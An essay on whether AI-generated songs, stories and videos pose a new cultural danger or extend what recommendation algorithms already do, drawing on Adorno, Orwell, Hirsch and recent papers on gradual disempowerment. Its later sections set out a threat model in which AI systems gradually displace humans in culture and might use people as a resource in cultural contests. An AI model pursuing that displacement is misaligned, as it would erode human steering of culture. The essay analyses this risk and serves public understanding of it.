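# Is machine-made culture a new danger, or more of what recommendation algorithms already do?

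## Making culture and choosing what people see

Machine-made culture consists of the songs, stories, images, articles and other works that artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce, usually after a person types a request. It became widespread in the 2020s, when text-to-image programs and chatbots came into general use. Some researchers think it could cause people to lose the power to shape their own culture.

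Critics had related fears long ago about firms that sold human-made works. The German philosophers Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer attacked what they called the culture industry, meaning mass culture that firms produce to a plan and sell as free choice. Later critics wrote of an attention economy, in which attention is scarce and media firms compete to capture and sell it. They now do much of this with algorithms that pick what each person sees next.

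Answering this question requires distinguishing production, curation and consumption, which blur in everyday talk. Production is making a cultural work. Curation is deciding which existing works reach which people, whether by an editor or an algorithm. Consumption is listening, reading or watching, and sometimes humming the tune afterwards or writing something similar. In old-fashioned radio, a songwriter produced the music, a programme director curated it, and the audience consumed it. AI can now take part in all three activities. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, call AI "both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture".

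### Recommenders and generators

A recommender is an algorithm that uses records of behaviour, such as what someone played, skipped or bought, to rank existing works by how a given person is likely to respond to them. *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes two common methods. Content filtering looks for items with attributes similar to those the person chose before, so a buyer of running shoes sees more running gear at a similar price. Collaborative filtering looks for people with overlapping histories. If two users liked the same films and music, the system may offer one of them a book that the other enjoyed. With both methods, the user sees the highest-scoring items. In the paper's evolutionary terms, recommenders add no variation to a culture because they make nothing new, but they affect which existing variants (rival versions of a song, a style or a belief)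 people keep and pass on.

A generator is an AI system that makes new works, usually in response to a prompt, a request or description in ordinary words. Developers build one by fitting a statistical model to an enormous collection of human works. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) explains that a text model breaks writing into words and estimates how probable long sequences of them are. It can then continue from a prompt by repeatedly predicting the next word. Related models produce pictures, songs and video. Human raters also score sample outputs, and developers use the scores to adjust the model. A generator's output need not match anything in the collection. For example, when asked for an armchair in the shape of an avocado, OpenAI's early image generator DALL·E could combine the two ideas in one coherent picture.

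Recommendation and generation can also be combined in one system. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. An ordinary recommender can only retrieve the best video in a fixed pool, even when nothing in the pool suits the viewer. Kuaishou's system predicts the viewer's interests from their viewing history, without a typed prompt, and then generates a video to fit. In a trial on advertising, on a platform with more than 400 million daily users, it raised ad revenue by up to 1.87 percent over a strong existing system. The boundary between recommending and creating was in dispute even before generators spread. The magazine article *When Curation Becomes Creation* had already described a "vanishing distinction between platforms and creators". The distinction is still usable, because Kuaishou's system predicts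 what a viewer wants in one step and makes a new video in another, so it makes sense to ask what each step contributes.

### Five degrees of human involvement

The phrase "AI-generated" covers works made in very different ways, and much of the argument depends on how much a person still does. A slow ballad about the last ferry of the season, for example, could involve a lot of human work or very little.

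In assisted making, a songwriter writes the ballad herself and uses AI for parts of the job. She might ask a chatbot for a rhyme, try a bridge it suggests, and let software balance the recording. She still decides what the song is, though the tool has some influence. As Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested phrasings guide what people end up writing.

In prompted making, someone types a request, such as a folk ballad with acoustic guitar about a last ferry, and a generator returns a finished recording with vocals. The person contributes a description and perhaps a choice among several results. *From Prompting to Describing* (2026), by two doctoral students at the Georgia Institute of Technology, sorts what people specify in 100 music prompts into seven categories: genre, mood, instrumentation, music theory, timbre, function and story. People can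 thus shape a fair amount of the music, though most of the notes still come from the machine. How much they contribute also varies, and *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026), which deals with writing, distinguishes short prompts, detailed prompts and long conversations in which the text takes shape.

In an automated pipeline, no person works on individual songs. The operator writes a script that drops thousands of subjects into a template, sends the prompts to a generator and uploads whatever comes back. He never hears the ferry ballad in the batch. Laranjeira (2026), in *75 mil músicas criadas por IA chegam por dia ao streaming*, writes that operators repeat the process thousands of times to flood services such as Spotify and Deezer and profit from plays and royalties.

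With autonomous agents, the person gives up the choice of subject as well. An agent is an AI system that carries out a long series of steps towards a goal without asking for approval at each one. For example, someone sets up an agent to have a music career, and it chooses ferries as a subject, generates the ballad and publishes it. The internet station claw.fm, which launched in February 2026, works this way. According to Product Hunt's *claw.fm* (2026), a launch notice, autonomous agents make every track and receive 75 percent of listeners' tips. The agents are not entirely autonomous, since a user first has to install the software, configure a file of music-making instructions and open a cryptocurrency wallet, according to the trade blog AI Musicpreneur. An algorithm then ranks the songs by plays, likes, tips and purchases, which gives listeners some influence over what comes next. Agents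 can also choose music without making any. RAIN News' *Four AI radio stations demonstrate potential and peril* reports that Andon Labs, a San Francisco research company, put AI models in charge of four stations, with budgets to acquire music.

Finally, AI systems can produce the ballad for other AI systems, which might rate it, rework it or train on it, and no person needs to hear it. The Hum FM, an online station, is a partial example. AI agents remix public-domain recordings every day and AI critics review the results, but the audience is still human, and the station sells memberships to people who want to read the reviews.

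Assisted and prompted making are ordinary in 2026, and so are pipelines, at least in music. The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new deliveries on peak days, according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, a company announcement. Deezer's count covers fully generated tracks, so it misses the songwriter who asked for a rhyme, and it does not separate one person's carefully prompted ballad from an operator's ten-thousandth upload. The fraud figures suggest that pipelines account for a good part of it. Up to 85 percent of the streams of such tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, and Deezer concludes that fraud is the main purpose of uploading them. (Deezer also licenses its detection software to others, which gives it some interest in the size of the problem.)

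Listeners seem to care how much of a song AI makes. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries that the polling firm Ipsos ran for Deezer, 45 percent accepted a favourite artist using AI to produce, mix or master tracks. But 54 percent found it unacceptable for that artist to use AI to create a full track with little human involvement (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*).

Agents that publish by themselves exist mostly as small ventures and experiments like the stations above. Two proposed labelling schemes have no separate level for work that no person asked for. The top level of *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* (2026), a scale from 0 to 5, is work that comes entirely from prompts, and the scale for writing in *A Faceted Proposal* ends at a multi-step pipeline. Culture made deliberately for machines is rarer still, but something close to it happens by accident.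 *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes a loop in which generated works end up in the data that developers use to train later models. In streaming fraud that uses automated accounts, one script makes the song and another plays it, although a person collects the money.

### Losing the ability to steer

The worry about steering is part of a wider argument about what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because none of them could run without people. As AI systems become cheaper or better substitutes for people, that dependence fades, and human influence gradually shrinks without any AI system having to seize power. They think the loss could become irreversible.

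Kulveit and colleagues allow that human culture might flourish as never before even as it becomes marginal. They compare the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider distribution than their ancestors had but whose cultures have little influence in the states around them. AI systems might make most entertainment and teaching material, still for human audiences. Kulveit and colleagues call this outcome "not obviously bad in and of itself" but say it would leave people "far less able to steer the evolution of culture". People steer culture when they write songs and textbooks, run schools, moderate forums, argue in reviews and campaign for the values they hold. Cultural disempowerment is the loss of that ability, and it could be complete even if every work were excellent.

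Culture shapes what people want, which makes cultural disempowerment hard to detect. In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) calls it self-concealing because people whose tastes have changed along with the culture may never feel that anything is missing. If that is right, a survey showing that listeners are content proves very little. But anyone could then assert the danger and dismiss the contentment, which is a good reason to look for changes that an outsider could observe.

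### A test of novelty

Suppose that curation stays the same and only the makers change. Does anything follow that no change in curation alone could produce?

A music service might use a single ranking rule, which promotes whatever each listener is likely to play to the end. If the service kept that rule but replaced its songwriters with music generators, and the music changed, the question would be whether a different ranking rule could have caused the same change with the songwriters still at work. The songwriters would have adapted to the different rule, because creators learn what platforms reward, as clickbait shows. The effects of curation therefore include whatever it induces people to make.

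That makes the test harder to pass than it first appears. If the songs grew shorter and more alike, this would not count as new, because a ranking that favours short, familiar songs can push human writers the same way. A better candidate would be a phrase that generators produce unusually often and that listeners neither like nor dislike. Ranking by listeners' responses would not reward it, so songwriters chasing the ranking would have no reason to converge on it. A curator could still promote the phrase on purpose, but if the test allowed for every rule a curator might invent, hardly anything would count as new. The test should therefore consider only the kinds of curation that exist, which for recommenders means ranking by predicted response.

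So the contrast in *Machine Culture* between recommenders, which add no variation, and generators, which do, cannot settle the question by itself. The songs that generators add may be the same ones people would have written under the same incentives. *Technohybridism* (2026) addresses a similar problem in the study of language and offers a way to separate the change that machines cause from the change that would happen anyway.

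Real platforms don't test the effects of AI authorship and curation separately either. Deezer keeps tracks it identifies as AI-generated out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, and in October 2026 it announced a switch that will let users remove them from search results too. Fully generated music accounts for only 1 to 3 percent of streams there. Because the makers and the curation changed together, that figure cannot show how the same songs would have done under an unchanged ranking.

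Kulveit and colleagues argue that machine production of culture is new, because culture has always depended on people to make it and pass it on, and earlier technologies, including recommenders, did not change that. Another view is that generation completes what curation began, because platforms already shaped what people made by choosing what to promote, and generators let them do without those people. Farrell and colleagues group large models with print, libraries and markets as ways of using what other people know and have made, which suggests that generating is itself a way of choosing from existing human culture.

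## What the older critiques said about the people who make culture

Several of the older critics thought about songwriters and novelists instead of taking them for granted. In 1941, one even considered what the music business would have to do if it had no songwriters. If AI endangers culture by removing the need for human makers, critics who took those makers for granted might have missed the danger. That would be understandable, since hardly anyone in the 1940s could imagine another source of songs.

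### Handmade songs, industrial promotion

In *On Popular Music*, Adorno argued that standardization separates popular music from serious music. A hit song follows a scheme that exists before anybody writes the song. The chorus has thirty-two bars, the melody stays within an octave and one note, and the song belongs to a known type, such as the mother song, the nonsense song or the lament for a lost girl. Each part has to begin and end on the expected harmonies. Whatever happens in between makes little difference, because the listener knows how the song will end, and a publisher could swap the opening of one chorus for the opening of countless others. Adorno complained that the scheme spares listeners the work of following the music: "The composition hears for the listener." In a Beethoven symphony, by contrast, a theme gets its meaning from its place in that one work. Adorno's distinction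 didn't depend on simplicity, and he granted that the melody of "Deep Purple" is harder to follow than most of Haydn's.

When songs are all alike, it is hard to think of one as a personal choice, so the industry adds touches that make each song seem individual. Adorno called this pseudo-individualization, which gives mass-produced culture "the halo of free choice or open market". His main example was improvisation in jazz. A player seems to invent freely for a few bars, but the harmony allows only so many ornaments, and players soon had a stock of standard ones. Labels for styles and bands have a similar effect. Fans took sides between swing and sweet, or between the bandleaders Benny Goodman and Guy Lombardo, though Adorno considered the material much the same.

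Adorno's judgment of jazz is the least reliable part of his critique. Morgan, in *Adorno and the political economy of communication*, defends him against the usual charge of elitism but also describes how little jazz he knew. In Germany he had mostly heard a local mixture of foxtrots and military marches, and later commercial American jazz, and he was relatively unaware of the great soloists. If he had known their records better, he might not have concluded that improvisers had run out of possibilities. His observations about how the business worked depend less on taste and matter more here.

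Factories standardize goods because machines turn out identical items cheaply. Adorno argued that this could not explain why hit songs were so alike, since songs that ignored the usual patterns would have cost a publisher no more. The composer, harmonizer and arranger divided the labour, but he thought they were only imitating a factory. Promotion and distribution were industrial, he wrote, "whereas the act of producing a song-hit still remains in a handicraft stage".

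He traced the patterns to competition instead. When a song did well, hundreds of imitations followed, and the most successful forms became standards. Then a few large agencies came to dominate the business, enforced those standards, and shut out songs that did not comply. Once a song met the minimum requirements, publishers, bands, radio and film could make it a success by repeating it until people recognized it. The song needed one feature to set it apart, but otherwise had to be as conventional as the rest.

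The 1941 essay attributes the sameness of songs to curation. People still wrote the songs one at a time, but a rule about which ones to promote made them alike. Creators who learn today what a platform's ranking rewards are in much the same position as those songwriters, so the essay already covers much of what critics now say about recommenders.

### Artists and those who control them

Two decades later, in *Culture Industry Reconsidered*, Adorno warned readers not to take the word "industry" too literally. He used it for standardized products, such as the Western, and rationalized distribution, "but not strictly to the production process". Film came closest to a factory, with its machinery, extensive division of labour and artists who did not own their equipment. He thought this lack of ownership showed in a "perennial conflict" between the artists and the people who controlled the industry.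 But he wrote that individual forms of production survived even in film.

Adorno did not expect much to come of the conflict. *The Culture Industry* (Adorno and Horkheimer, 1944), the essay that made the term famous, had already discussed quarrels between a studio's artistic experts and its sponsors and censors. Adorno and Horkheimer saw these mostly as a clash of interests, though they allowed that a specialist's reputation sometimes sheltered "a last remnant of objective independence". They argued that the director Orson Welles could break the rules because the industry regarded his departures as calculated, and that such exceptions made the rules look stronger. Talent scouts and studio competitions absorbed whatever spontaneity the public still showed, and performers had usually adapted to the industry long before it put them on display.

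These critics knew that people made the works and included those people in their accounts, but doubted that they could change much. That is a historical claim about how much artists restrained firms, and the essays support it with anecdotes.

The distinction between handmade works and industrial promotion is also not always clear. Adorno and Horkheimer described gags, effects and jokes as the work of specialists, with a range so narrow that an office could parcel them out. If they were right, some creative work was already close to routine in 1944, at least in film and radio. Neither of them took back what the 1941 essay had said about songwriting.

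### The forecast of 1941

Adorno thought that the old-fashioned way of writing songs suited the industry because it helped hide how a few agencies controlled what people heard. He believed listeners would resist if they saw this control plainly. Nobody needs a hit song to stay alive, so people think of music as a matter of taste and free choice, and ideas of individuality are stronger there than almost anywhere else. A buyer who accepts that one box of breakfast cereal is like the next would be more annoyed to learn that a cartel had chosen their favourite song in advance.

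The industry therefore had to keep up the illusion of individual achievement and, Adorno added, "to a certain extent, even the reality". Songwriters supplied that reality because they were individuals who worked more or less by hand. A listener could believe that a song expressed something because a person had in fact written it.

Adorno wrote that if the industry did away with the handicraft elements altogether, "a synthetic means of hiding standardization would have to be evolved". He added, "Its elements are even now in existence."

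Adorno gave the idea only those two sentences and did not say who or what would write the songs. He did not list the elements either, but the rest of the essay contains likely candidates. The next passage, on pseudo-individualization, covers stock improvisations and rival labels, both of which can make uniform material seem varied. A few pages later he explained how dance bands hid their arrangers. The arranger devised most of what audiences admired, and Adorno thought arrangers were probably the most competent musicians in the United States. Publicity credited the bandleader, who stood in front of the crowd and looked spontaneous. Adorno thought this was partly meant to keep listeners from suspecting that somebody had fixed the music beforehand. A band could presumably hide a machine in the same way.

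In the later essay, Adorno makes the forecast more definite, saying that the culture industry promotes "supposedly great personalities" more diligently the more dehumanized its methods and content become. If the same is true of generators, firms will put more effort into faces, names and life stories as people do less of the composing. Anyone can check this by looking at how firms present performers who do not exist.

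Adorno and Horkheimer also gave reason to doubt that the industry needs a synthetic disguise, because people may accept control that they can see. Three years after the 1941 essay, they wrote that the people at the top were "no longer so interested in concealing monopoly". Film and radio companies called themselves industries, published their directors' incomes, and used the fact that they were businesses to justify what they sold. By the 1960s Adorno thought that audiences half saw through the deception and went along with it, because their lives would seem intolerable without these satisfactions, however poor.

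The two texts are partly compatible, since a studio can be frank about wanting money and still prefer that nobody notice how alike its films are. But according to the 1941 argument, concentration and control must be hidden, while according to the 1944 essay, monopolies make little effort to hide. If the 1941 argument is right, a label telling listeners that a music generator wrote a song, not a person, should put many of them off, whereas if the 1944 essay is right, most would not care and would keep listening.

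In the Ipsos survey for Deezer, a small majority objected to a favourite artist leaving a full track largely to AI. This seems to support the earlier argument better, but only weakly. Someone who dislikes machine-made songs may miss the person behind them or worry about musicians' incomes, and neither is resistance to a few firms controlling what people hear. People also don't always act on their survey answers when they listen to music.

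### Loose control and tight control

Sociologists who studied cultural firms in the following decades dropped most of the politics but kept the division between making and promoting. In *Processing Fads and Fashions*, Hirsch (1972) asked how book publishers, record companies and film companies cope when they cannot tell what will sell. He sampled trade papers such as *Billboard* and *Variety* and did 53 interviews with people at all levels of publishing, recording and broadcasting.

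They had three ways of coping. They employed talent scouts, promoters and press agents to deal with artists and others outside the firm. They released far more than they expected to succeed, because a new item took little capital and demand was very uncertain, then concentrated the promotion money on a few releases. And they courted gatekeepers, such as popular radio stations, whose help could make a record a hit. Gatekeepers had reason to be wary, since a station that played whatever the record companies wanted would damage its own reputation.

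Hirsch studied how new products pass through successive filters before reaching the public. In a later retrospective, *Cultural Industries Revisited*, he called his 1972 paper a "depoliticized" exploration of what Adorno had treated as the industrialization of high culture. He said he had emphasized the middle, "throughput" phase between artists and audiences. The system needs artists to begin the process, but Hirsch explains what becomes popular by what happens at later stages.

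Sociologists of these industries describe the arrangement as loose control of creativity and tight control of circulation. A record company lets a band work more or less as it likes, partly because nobody knows how to produce a hit on demand, but tightly controls marketing and distribution. But this freedom has limits. Ryan's *Making Capital From Culture* (1992) examines how corporations rationalize both the creative stage and the marketplace, and calls the rationalizing of the creative stage "the formatting of creativity". The thirty-two-bar chorus would be an early example. Later accounts of the cultural industries describe control over creators as still loose, but tighter than before.

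Researchers did take creators for granted in one respect. *User-generated content, free labour and the cultural industries* points out that, until recently, only a very small proportion of the thousands of studies of cultural production had dealt with creative labour. Researchers who seldom asked what it was like to write songs for a living were unlikely to ask what would happen if that job disappeared.

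Creators have an even smaller role in the idea of an attention economy. On that view, a song or an article is a way to keep someone there long enough to see an advertisement, and anything that keeps them as long will do, whether it is a newspaper column, a cat video or a generated clip. If so, firms will switch to generated material wherever it holds attention more cheaply, and the familiar complaints about distraction and clickbait will apply with more force. The view gives no reason to expect a new kind of effect. Kuaishou's trial of generated video fits this view, since the company judged the trial by advertising revenue.

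### Writing machines and their owners

Some writers of the period did imagine machines as authors. George Orwell's *The Prevention of Literature* (1946) is mainly about threats to free thought, but it remarks in passing that it would "probably not be beyond human ingenuity to write books by machinery". Orwell thought the process had already begun. Disney made films in what was essentially a factory, where artists had to give up their individual styles. Tired hacks wrote radio features to instructions, and producers and censors then cut their work into shape. Literary schools advertised ready-made plots, a formula for constructing more, and packs of cards marked with characters and situations. These packs were primitive generators, since customers could produce a story by shuffling and dealing the human material printed on the cards.

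Orwell also explained why a ruler would want such a thing. He argued that a novelist who has to misrepresent his own feelings loses the ability to invent, so a dictatorship cannot get good prose by giving orders, and good prose would endanger it anyway. If a totalitarian state still wanted literature, it would remove imagination, and as far as possible even consciousness, from the writing. Bureaucrats would outline the books, and so many people would then work on each one that it would be no more individual than a Ford car.

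Adorno's *On Popular Music* treats human songwriters as useful to those in control because they provide cover. Orwell sees human writers as an obstacle in *The Prevention of Literature*, because their minds do not work on command, and he describes mechanical methods as a way around them. Both arguments could be true of the same firm at different times, but only Orwell's gives a ruler a positive reason to get rid of human writers.

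Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) includes a machine that writes songs. Willison (2025) reproduced the two passages about it under the description "George Orwell predicts generative AI". The machine, called a versificator, composes sentimental songs for the proles, the mass of ordinary people, and produces the words "without any human intervention whatever". A sub-section of the Music Department publishes the songs, as part of a chain of departments that supply the proles with entertainment. The composition is automated, but the state runs the process, and its officials have decided that there will be songs, for whom, and roughly of what sort.

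Other authors put the machine in different hands. McCray, in *What Is Authorship When Machines Can Write?*, retells Roald Dahl's story "The Great Automatic Grammatizator", from 1953. An engineer and failed writer named Adolph Knipe persuades his boss to build a computing engine that writes fiction. The stories are mediocre and cheap. Knipe undersells human authors and then offers them a "golden contract", under which he pays them to stop writing and let him use their names. The names are as good an example as one could ask for of a synthetic means of hiding what the firm is doing, since a reader who buys the book sees a human author on it. (In the same year, as McCray notes, the computer scientist Christopher Strachey had a real machine in Manchester composing love letters from a vocabulary of about 70 words.)

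The novelist Italo Calvino is an exception to the pattern of people controlling the machines. In a 1967 lecture, he thought it inevitable that machines would compose poems and novels, because writing was a "combinatorial game" and an author on a good day was already a "writing machine". In McCray's telling, no ministry or businessman directs the machine Calvino imagined. But Calvino was talking about what authors do, and the question of who controls a culture hardly arises.

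Quillette's *Reading Orwell in the Age of AI* argues that Orwell's preoccupation with state power misled him. People now take up machine writing without any bureaucrat compelling them, and the results are not always the rubbish he expected. That is a fair criticism of Orwell but a weaker one of his period, because Dahl's Knipe relies on lower prices and writers' need to feed their children rather than on police.

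### With the creators gone

Adorno's argument implies that if generators replaced the songwriters but the agencies stayed, the songs would remain about as standardized as they were. The standards came from a rule about promotion that is still in force. The packaging would probably change, with more invented personality to make up for the missing people.

Hirsch's findings suggest that generators will lead to even more releases. Firms overproduced because new items were cheap to make and success was hard to predict. Generators make the items cheaper without making success easier to predict. More then depends on whoever filters the releases, and the scouts who looked for artists have less to do. Orwell would add that those in charge can control generators more fully than they could ever control writers.

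Apart from Orwell's point, these are mostly stronger versions of what the critics had already described, so the charge that they took creators for granted is too broad. At least some of them could imagine creators disappearing, and Adorno's reasoning suggests that the music would stay much the same without them.

None of the older critics considered a maker with tendencies of its own. Adorno imagined a new disguise for the old songs, and Orwell's versificator produces what the Music Department wants. Adorno and Horkheimer thought that commercial agencies only appeared to be in command, and that the power of society as a whole forced the system on them, so a culture could drift without anyone steering it. But the pressure in their account comes from ownership, the market and the habits of audiences. That does not explain why generators overuse a phrase that neither the owner nor the listeners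 wanted.

The older critics also assumed that someone powerful at the centre would own the machine. Their model was radio, which Adorno and Horkheimer complained had turned everyone into a listener with no means of answering back. A person who types a request for a ballad and gets one is doing something the radio audience could not. The critics might have replied that this is pseudo-individualization again, since Adorno compared popular music to a "multiple-choice questionnaire" and a prompt could be a longer questionnaire. Whether that reply works depends on how much of the result the prompt determines.

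All of these systems need an audience. Standardized songs are meant to produce standardized reactions, plugging works on people's memories, and the songs in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* are made for the proles. Adorno and Horkheimer wrote that advanced technology had in principle made the masses "redundant as producers", but they meant workers in general and did not suggest that the culture industry could do without customers.

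## The view that machine production is the new element

Adorno and Horkheimer could assume that a song needs listeners. Kulveit and colleagues build their case on that need. They define culture to include beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media, and treat it as a collection of variants that compete to spread and last. Until now, a variant could survive only if people, whom they call its hosts, remembered it, used it and passed it on.

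### The argument in five steps

Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Cultural variants have always needed human hosts to survive and spread.
2. This need kept culture roughly compatible with human welfare.
3. Earlier technologies changed how people took part in culture but never replaced them.
4. AI could gradually replace human thinking in every role it plays in culture.
5. As that happens, the feedback that kept culture compatible with human welfare will weaken.

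Culture's need for human hosts protected people in two ways. Practices that helped people, such as a craft technique or a way of settling disputes, made communities more successful and spread along with them. Harmful variants also spread, by playing on people's weaknesses or by force, but one that crippled its community tended to disappear when that community lost out to its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to natural selection, which often supports animals' welfare without aiming at it, because a starving or injured animal leaves few offspring.

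Kulveit and colleagues admit that the protection is weak. It stops a culture from ruining the people who carry it, but a culture can still make people miserable for centuries. The researchers think this unplanned protection is harder to appreciate than deliberate steering, because nobody has ever seen a culture without it.

Sceptics are most likely to attack the claim about earlier technologies. The printing press changed how culture spreads, the video camera changed how people make it, and web analytics changed how firms track it. In each case, people still did the writing, filming and watching. Recommenders fit this pattern less well, since they do much of what a radio programme director used to do. The claim holds only if it means that culture as a whole still needed people, not that people kept every job in it.

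People now make cultural works, choose among them, pass them on and respond to them. Kulveit and colleagues forecast that AI will move into all these roles for ordinary reasons. AI is cheap and can tailor a story to one reader. An AI companion can offer patience and affection that most people can't easily get from others. Once much of culture runs through AI, avoiding it will be hard, much as it is hard to deal with the legal system without a lawyer. These reasons explain why machines would make and deliver culture for people, but they do much less to explain why machines would become its audience, which the full argument also requires.

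The case for this view is theoretical. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, which presents a version of it, appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2025. It is a position paper, so it argues for a view rather than reporting experiments.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Relative disempowerment, one of two outcomes Kulveit and colleagues distinguish, is one in which human culture flourishes but has little influence. They compare it to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America and concede that it is "not obviously bad". AI systems would make most works, and would also select and interpret them for each person. Human artists would work in niches or direct AI systems that make the works, and some would write mainly for AI consumers, as creators now write for recommendation algorithms.

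In absolute disempowerment, people are worse off in absolute terms, not just less influential. Culture might change so fast and become so strange that people could neither understand it nor benefit from it, or it might actively harm them. Radical movements already capture some people, and AI systems could use most people as a resource in cultural contests that those people barely understand.

Someone who judges a culture by how much people enjoy it might accept the relative kind. To object, they would have to value steering the culture for its own sake or expect the relative kind to lead to the other. Kulveit and colleagues suggest it could, because people already fall for harmful ideologies and hyper-engaging content, and harmful drift may speed up if they cannot keep these in check. The paper does not estimate how likely this is.

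The relative kind is also more familiar. It involves an audience that enjoys what it gets but has no say in it, which is close to what Adorno and Horkheimer thought radio had produced. There is much less evidence that a culture could carry on without its audience.

### Machines as a source of new variants

Brinkmann and colleagues give the most developed account of how AI enters cultural evolution, which they divide into variation, transmission and selection. Variation is the range of versions in circulation, transmission is how people learn them from one another, and selection is how some become more common. Their example is Europe between 1300 and 1600, when gunpowder arrived from China and added variation, the printing press changed how ideas were transmitted, and a revived taste for classical art changed which ideas were selected.

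They argue that AI affects variation, transmission and selection at once. Generators add variants. Chatbots transmit knowledge, somewhat as teachers do, and could help preserve dying languages. But chatbots work poorly for languages and communities with little training data, so people from these communities who use one to polish their writing may lose some of what makes it distinctive. Recommenders affect selection, as do the people who rate a model's answers during training.

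Their best evidence for machine variation comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. Its move 37 in the second game had, by its own model's estimate, a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. AlphaGo had learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and played itself 4.9 million times in three days.

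Human play changed afterwards. By one measure, professional players' decisions had barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then suddenly got better. The players copied the machine's ideas but also came up with moves unlike its play or earlier human play.

AlphaGo shows that a machine can find something people had missed for centuries and bring it into their culture. It is weaker evidence about songs and stories. A Go program can test by itself whether a strange move works because the game has a fixed rule for winning, and songs and stories have no such rule. Brinkmann and colleagues make a similar distinction, saying that language models, unlike AlphaGo, "primarily learn to reproduce human cultural output". They also note that image generators may be limited to concepts people have already defined, though new combinations of old concepts can still be inventive.

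*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) tested whether a machine's discoveries can persist after the machine is gone. The researchers set up 30 small populations, each with five generations of eight members. In 15 of the populations, three members of the first generation were machines, and everyone else was human. The machines had a lasting effect on how these populations solved problems when the machines found strategies that people usually miss but can easily learn and pass on.

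So a few machines, present only at the start, can change what people do later. But people passed the strategies on through the later generations, and a strategy that nobody could learn would have died out unless machines stayed to use it. The experiment supports the claim that machines add new variants, but it also shows that people still determine which ones last. Its problems, like those in Go, had better and worse solutions, so the results may not apply to taste in music.

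In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari contrasts AI with older media more boldly. He calls AI the first technology that can "make decisions and create new ideas by itself". He says that gramophones played people's music but "couldn't compose new symphonies", and that people decided how to use every earlier tool.

Harari is right that gramophones could not compose, but Strachey's computer in Manchester was already composing love letters in the 1950s, and nobody saw it as a turning point in history. The change since then is in the quality and variety of the output. Harari's claim is also narrower than the one Kulveit and colleagues need. A gramophone that could compose would put composers out of work, but somebody would still have to like the records. His contrast supports the idea that AI can replace people as makers of culture, but leaves open whether it can replace them as hosts.

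Brinkmann and colleagues are less alarmed than either. They expect people and machines to make culture together, and they point out that cars did not end people's interest in running. They also say that measuring how much cultural change comes from algorithms is an unsolved problem.

### Sahoo's three displacements and index

Sahoo turns the argument of Kulveit and colleagues into three categories of AI displacing people that a government might measure. In production displacement, AI works draw attention away from human ones because they are cheaper and more personal, and human makers lose income and reach. In selection displacement, algorithms decide which works and ideas people come across. In participation displacement, AI companions, tutors and therapists replace the people someone would otherwise have talked to about their beliefs. Sahoo considers this last category the most profound,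 since people form their values partly in conversation.

He considers AI's ability to replace people in culture decisive, because earlier technologies, including recommendation algorithms, only shaped what people did. But he also writes that recommenders already determine which works reach which people, and he treats social media as the nearest precedent for the danger. Machines therefore began replacing people in selecting works before generative AI existed. If AI brings a new kind of danger, it must come from replacing people in production and participation, or from combining these with selection.

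To track these changes, Sahoo proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index. It is a weighted sum of four sub-indices, each between 0 and 1, where a higher number means more human influence or more diversity:

- Production is the share of people's attention that goes to works made mainly by humans.
- Selection is the share of curation decisions that a person can meaningfully override, with more weight for channels that reach more people.
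- Participation is the time people spend interacting with other people, as a share of all the time they spend interacting with people or AI.
- Diversity compares the variety of AI-made culture with that of the human culture in the same place, up to a maximum of 1.

The production score is based on attention rather than uploads, so it can stay high even when a large number of generated works are uploaded. Fully generated tracks get only 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer, so music there would score between 0.97 and 0.99 if streams are a fair measure of attention.

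The weights add up to 1, and Sahoo would have citizen assemblies choose them. Suppose an assembly weights all four equally and a country scores 0.9 for production, 0.6 for selection, 0.8 for participation and 0.7 for diversity. Its index is then

0.25 × (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.7) = 0.75.

If generated works become so popular that production falls by 0.4, to 0.5, the index drops to 0.65. It drops to the same value if people keep making the works but hand much more of the curation to algorithms, so that selection falls by 0.4, to 0.2. Because the index is the same in both cases, we can't use it to decide whether machine production is the new element or curation was the problem all along.

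Sahoo's scheme partly avoids this problem because a sharp enough fall in any one sub-index within a year triggers a review, regardless of the total, so a regulator would at least know which sub-index had fallen. But the production score measures only who made the works people pay attention to, and it could fall to zero even if the songs stayed the same. The diversity score is based on content, but Sahoo describes it as covering both AI-made and AI-curated works, while his formula counts only AI-made ones. To find out whether machine authorship changes a culture, someone would still have to compare human and machine works under the same curation.

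The index is an early proposal. Sahoo, the sole author, presented the paper at a workshop of a 2026 machine-learning conference and leaves testing to future work.

### Four predictions

Kulveit and colleagues do not list predictions, but their argument implies at least four, and these depend on machine production to different degrees.

If machines replace human makers while curation stays the same, the content of culture should shift. But a new generation of human songwriters can also change popular music under an unchanged ranking rule, so good evidence would show a shift towards the tendencies of machine generators in particular. Experiments on production bias (a consistent direction in how makers alter what they remake) test for this kind of shift.

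Variants that are easy for machines to reproduce should also gain ground. Kulveit and colleagues expect variants to have an advantage if AI systems can easily understand and transmit them, or if they benefit AI systems. Their early example is Sydney, a volatile chatbot persona that other models readily imitate. Being easy for machines to understand can help a work even without generators, since people already write titles and tags so that search engines and recommenders will pick them up. But a recommender passes on a song unchanged, so being easy for machines to reproduce helps a song only once machines make songs.

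Kulveit and colleagues also predict that culture will change faster than people can adapt. Societies have slowly learned to live with spam, online radicalization and social media addiction, but they worry that AI will produce subtler versions of these problems before people have learned to resist the earlier ones. They think this could happen even if machines kept choosing whatever people find appealing.

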